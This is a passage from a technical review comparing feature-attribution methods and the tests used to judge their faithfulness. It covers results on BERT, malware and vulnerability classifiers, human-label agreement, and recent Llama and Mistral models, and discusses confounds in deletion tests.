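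The result also supports a different score than the planted shortcuts do. The norm of the products of gradient and input did best here, but it changes when the axes of the embedding rotate. The length of the raw gradient, which did best on BERT in the study by Bastings and colleagues, corresponds to saliency with an L2 norm and reached only 0.57.

Zaman and Belinkov argue that deletion tests can't separate the methods properly, because masked inputs are unlike the training data and add noise. They cite the standard deviation of results across methods, which was 0.25 in the translation test but only 0.01 in comprehensiveness, a deletion test. These figures are on different scales, a correlation and a change in probability, so comparing them can't show how noisy either test is. Repeating the deletion test with several masks would show how noisy that test is.

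### Three security classifiers

He and colleagues ran deletion tests on DAMD for Android malware, DR-VGG for Windows malware and VulDeePecker for vulnerable code. They replaced the 25 top-ranked functions, or 10 code tokens for VulDeePecker, with regions from harmless samples. The first number in each cell is the average fall in the classifier's probability of "malicious" or "vulnerable", and the second is the running time in seconds per sample:

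| Method | DAMD | DR-VGG | VulDeePecker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.099 / 0.025 | 0.077 / 0.10 | 0.355 / 0.0016 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.130 / 2.4 | 0.103 / 4.0 | 0.395 / 0.53 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.118 / 1.6 | 0.086 / 1.7 | 0.550 / 0.058 |
| LIME | 0.119 / 460 | 0.073 / 54 | 0.345 / 3.4 |
| LEMNA | 0.092 / 1,800 | 0.078 / 1,400 | 0.248 / 43 |
| Shapley values | 0.119 / 1,500 | 0.063 / 210 | 0.486 / 8.2 |

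DeepLIFT resembles a gradient method but passes differences from a baseline back through the layers. In each column, a method that uses the network's internals did best and took seconds at most. Such methods didn't always beat those that don't use the internals, since Shapley values came second on VulDeePecker, and LIME and Shapley values matched DeepLIFT on DAMD. LEMNA came last on VulDeePecker, which is the kind of recurrent network it was designed for.

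Masking whole units took much less time than masking single entries. For an Android app, LIME needed 45,000 seconds when masking entries and 4,700 when masking functions, while LEMNA's time fell from 54,000 to 770 seconds. For Windows programs, LIME went from 1,300 to 73 seconds and LEMNA from 3,900 to 1,800. These timings come from 20 samples per classifier. Only their rough size is reliable, because they don't agree well with the times in the table, where LIME takes 460 seconds for an Android app.

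He and colleagues also tested a shortcut that an analyst might take with existing software, listing the top-scored entries and picking the functions that contain the most of them. Suppose function A has entries with scores of 0.50, 0.02 and 0.02, and function B has entries with scores of 0.11, 0.10 and 0.10. Three of the top four entries belong to B, so the shortcut picks B, even though A's scores add up to 0.54 and B's to only 0.31.

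In one experiment, choosing functions by counting highlighted instructions instead of pooling all the scores made the fall in the model's output smaller, by an average of 55 percent for Android apps and 31 percent for Windows programs. The reduction ranged from 21 percent, for the plain gradient on Windows programs, to 64 percent, for DeepLIFT on Android apps. On average, the two procedures shared fewer than half of their selected functions. An analyst who wants to find functions should therefore pool all the scores rather than work from a list of highlighted instructions, though part of pooling's advantage may come from selecting longer functions.

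### Agreement with people

He and colleagues also tested 13 Windows files from three malware programs, in which experts had marked the malicious functions. They measured the probability that a malicious function ranks above a harmless one, which is 0.5 for random scores. Their full system, which uses a retrained classifier and combines several methods, did better than integrated gradients on the original classifier in all 13 files. In one file with 6 malicious functions among 804, the full system scored 0.84 and integrated gradients scored 0.28.

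This is the measure an analyst cares about, because it predicts how much code they will have to read before finding the malicious part. It doesn't show why integrated gradients scored 0.28. The attribution scores may have misrepresented what the classifier relied on, or the classifier may have relied on harmless functions that often accompany malware. Three of the 13 files contain only one malicious function, so the result for each of those files depends on that function's rank alone.

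Mihaila trains an explainer on human labels. A small network receives the attention weights between each token and BERT's classification token, and learns to predict which tokens people would mark. On each of three tasks, its predictions matched the human labels better than those of twelve established methods, even though its training data came only from the other two tasks. Its F1 was 0.40 for film reviews, 0.47 for ungrammatical sentences and 0.47 for hate speech, compared with 0.35, 0.36 and 0.40 for the best established methods.

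All twelve established methods did worse on the ungrammatical sentences than random selection, which scored 0.39. Each of the twelve had to highlight its top 15 tokens, which meant highlighting every token in sentences of 15 tokens or fewer. The new explainer could choose how many tokens to highlight, so the comparison partly measures the effect of being allowed to highlight fewer.

Mihaila considers agreement with people a more principled standard for high-stakes uses than deletion tests, which lack a known right answer. Agreement is a reasonable standard for showing readers the evidence for a correct verdict, but a poor one for finding a model's mistakes. The explainer has learned what people consider relevant, and the mistakes worth finding are those where the model used something else. People also disagree with one another. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement among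 the annotators was 0.84 for film reviews but 0.46 for hate speech.

### Current language models

The planted-shortcut and translation tests used LSTMs, BERT and XLM-R, which all date from 2019 or earlier. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) compared methods on Llama-3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and on Mistral-7B. It started from an existing test that keeps each token with a probability equal to its score, so a method that gives every token a high score keeps more text and appears to do better. On IMDB reviews, random scores kept about 80 words, gradient methods about 20, and Value Zeroing, a masking method that sets a token's internal representation to zero, kept 8. Random scores therefore reached 0.132 for sufficiency, while no established method exceeded 0.089.

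Huang and Chan correct this by raising all the scores of a text to the same power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of tokens. For example, scores of 0.64 and 0.16 keep 40 percent of two tokens on average. Taking square roots turns them into 0.8 and 0.4, which keep 60 percent without changing the ranking. They repeat the test for shares from 5 to 95 percent and calculate the area under the curve.

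In each cell below, the first number measures how well the high-scoring tokens preserve the output, and the second measures how much removing those tokens changes the output. Both are averages over five datasets, and higher is better.

| Method | Llama 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 / 0.919 | 0.454 / 0.520 | 0.593 / 0.420 |
| Attention, last layer | 0.493 / 0.768 | 0.461 / 0.507 | 0.619 / 0.416 |
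| Gradient | 0.500 / 0.878 | 0.467 / 0.490 | 0.603 / 0.385 |
| Gradient times input | 0.504 / 0.878 | 0.467 / 0.493 | 0.595 / 0.372 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.504 / 0.864 | 0.458 / 0.499 | 0.601 / 0.366 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.495 / 0.766 | 0.463 / 0.516 | 0.593 / 0.378 |
| Random | 0.427 / 0.779 | 0.365 / 0.499 | 0.510 / 0.377 |

Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, combines gradients with attention. It has the best second number on all three models, but its lead on Llama 8B comes from one dataset, BoolQ, where the values are several times larger than elsewhere. Its average over the other four datasets ranks fourth, behind Value Zeroing, attention and DeepLIFT. Huang and Chan also chose the number of layers it uses for each model and dataset based on its results on the same measures.

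Random scores did surprisingly well when the test removed tokens. On Llama 8B they beat attention and Value Zeroing, and on Llama 70B they beat gradient times input and integrated gradients. For Mistral on SST2, they beat every method. When the test kept tokens, every method in the table beat random scores on average.

Some findings from older models also hold for newer ones. Integrated gradients still has no consistent advantage over simpler gradient methods, although it took 6.45 seconds per review on Llama 8B, compared with 0.63 for gradient times input. Masking is still slow, with Value Zeroing taking 45 seconds. But gradient methods do not always beat masking. In a standard deletion test that counts how often the predicted label changes, Value Zeroing did best of the established methods on Llama 8B, and attention did best on Mistral. Huang and Chan didn't vary the pooling rule, so the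 advice to use the gradient's L2 norm is still based only on results from BERT.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) gives a reason not to trust a score just because several methods agree on it, even when no test is decisive. The researchers scored features that a second network had extracted from a language model's internal vectors, and compared the scores with the measured effects of changing those features directly. Agreement among SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input did not track agreement with those effects. In a kind of planted test, the methods did well above chance at recovering sentiment that the researchers had inserted, but they failed to locate deletions.

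### Shared masks and large units

Deletion tests can favour a method that uses the same mask. Huang and Chan point out that Value Zeroing measures the effect of zeroing a token, so in theory no method should beat it when the test zeroes tokens and measures the change in probability. They count changed labels partly for this reason. The advantage is certain only if the test uses the identical mask and removes a single token. When it removes several, redundant tokens such as the two insults can disrupt the ranking. Walker and Ewetz remove whole sentences from a prompt, which similarly favours the methods that mask whole sentences over those that score tokens.

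He and colleagues retrain the classifier with the same kind of replacement that the test makes, so the overlap extends to the classifier. After retraining, the falls grew by 3 to 82 percent, usually most for the gradient methods. The explanations may have improved, but the retrained classifier would react more strongly to such replacements even without better explanations. Their combined explainer has a related problem, because it weights each method by the fall that the method achieves on the same input, and its reported advantage of 5 to 30 percent over a plain sum is measured by that same fall.

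Unit size also distorts deletion tests. Replacing a function of 1,000 instructions changes far more of the input than replacing one of 10, so a method that prefers long functions can produce a large fall without finding the malicious ones. Short inputs can instead hide differences between methods. VulDeePecker's inputs have on the order of 10 tokens, and the test uses only those with more than 10. If an input has 11 tokens and the test replaces 10, any two rankings share at least nine of the replaced tokens, so the test barely distinguishes them.

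In one comparison, He and colleagues controlled for size by replacing as many top-scored single vector entries as the top 25 functions contained. With integrated gradients on the original classifiers, the malware probability for Android apps fell by 0.078, compared with 0.130 when whole functions were replaced. For Windows programs, it rose by 0.033 instead of falling by 0.103. The amount of replaced input therefore can't explain the whole effect of replacing functions. However, a whole block of harmless code may itself lower the malware probability in a way that scattered harmless entries would not. Replacing randomly chosen functions of similar length would show how much of the fall comes from the inserted code.
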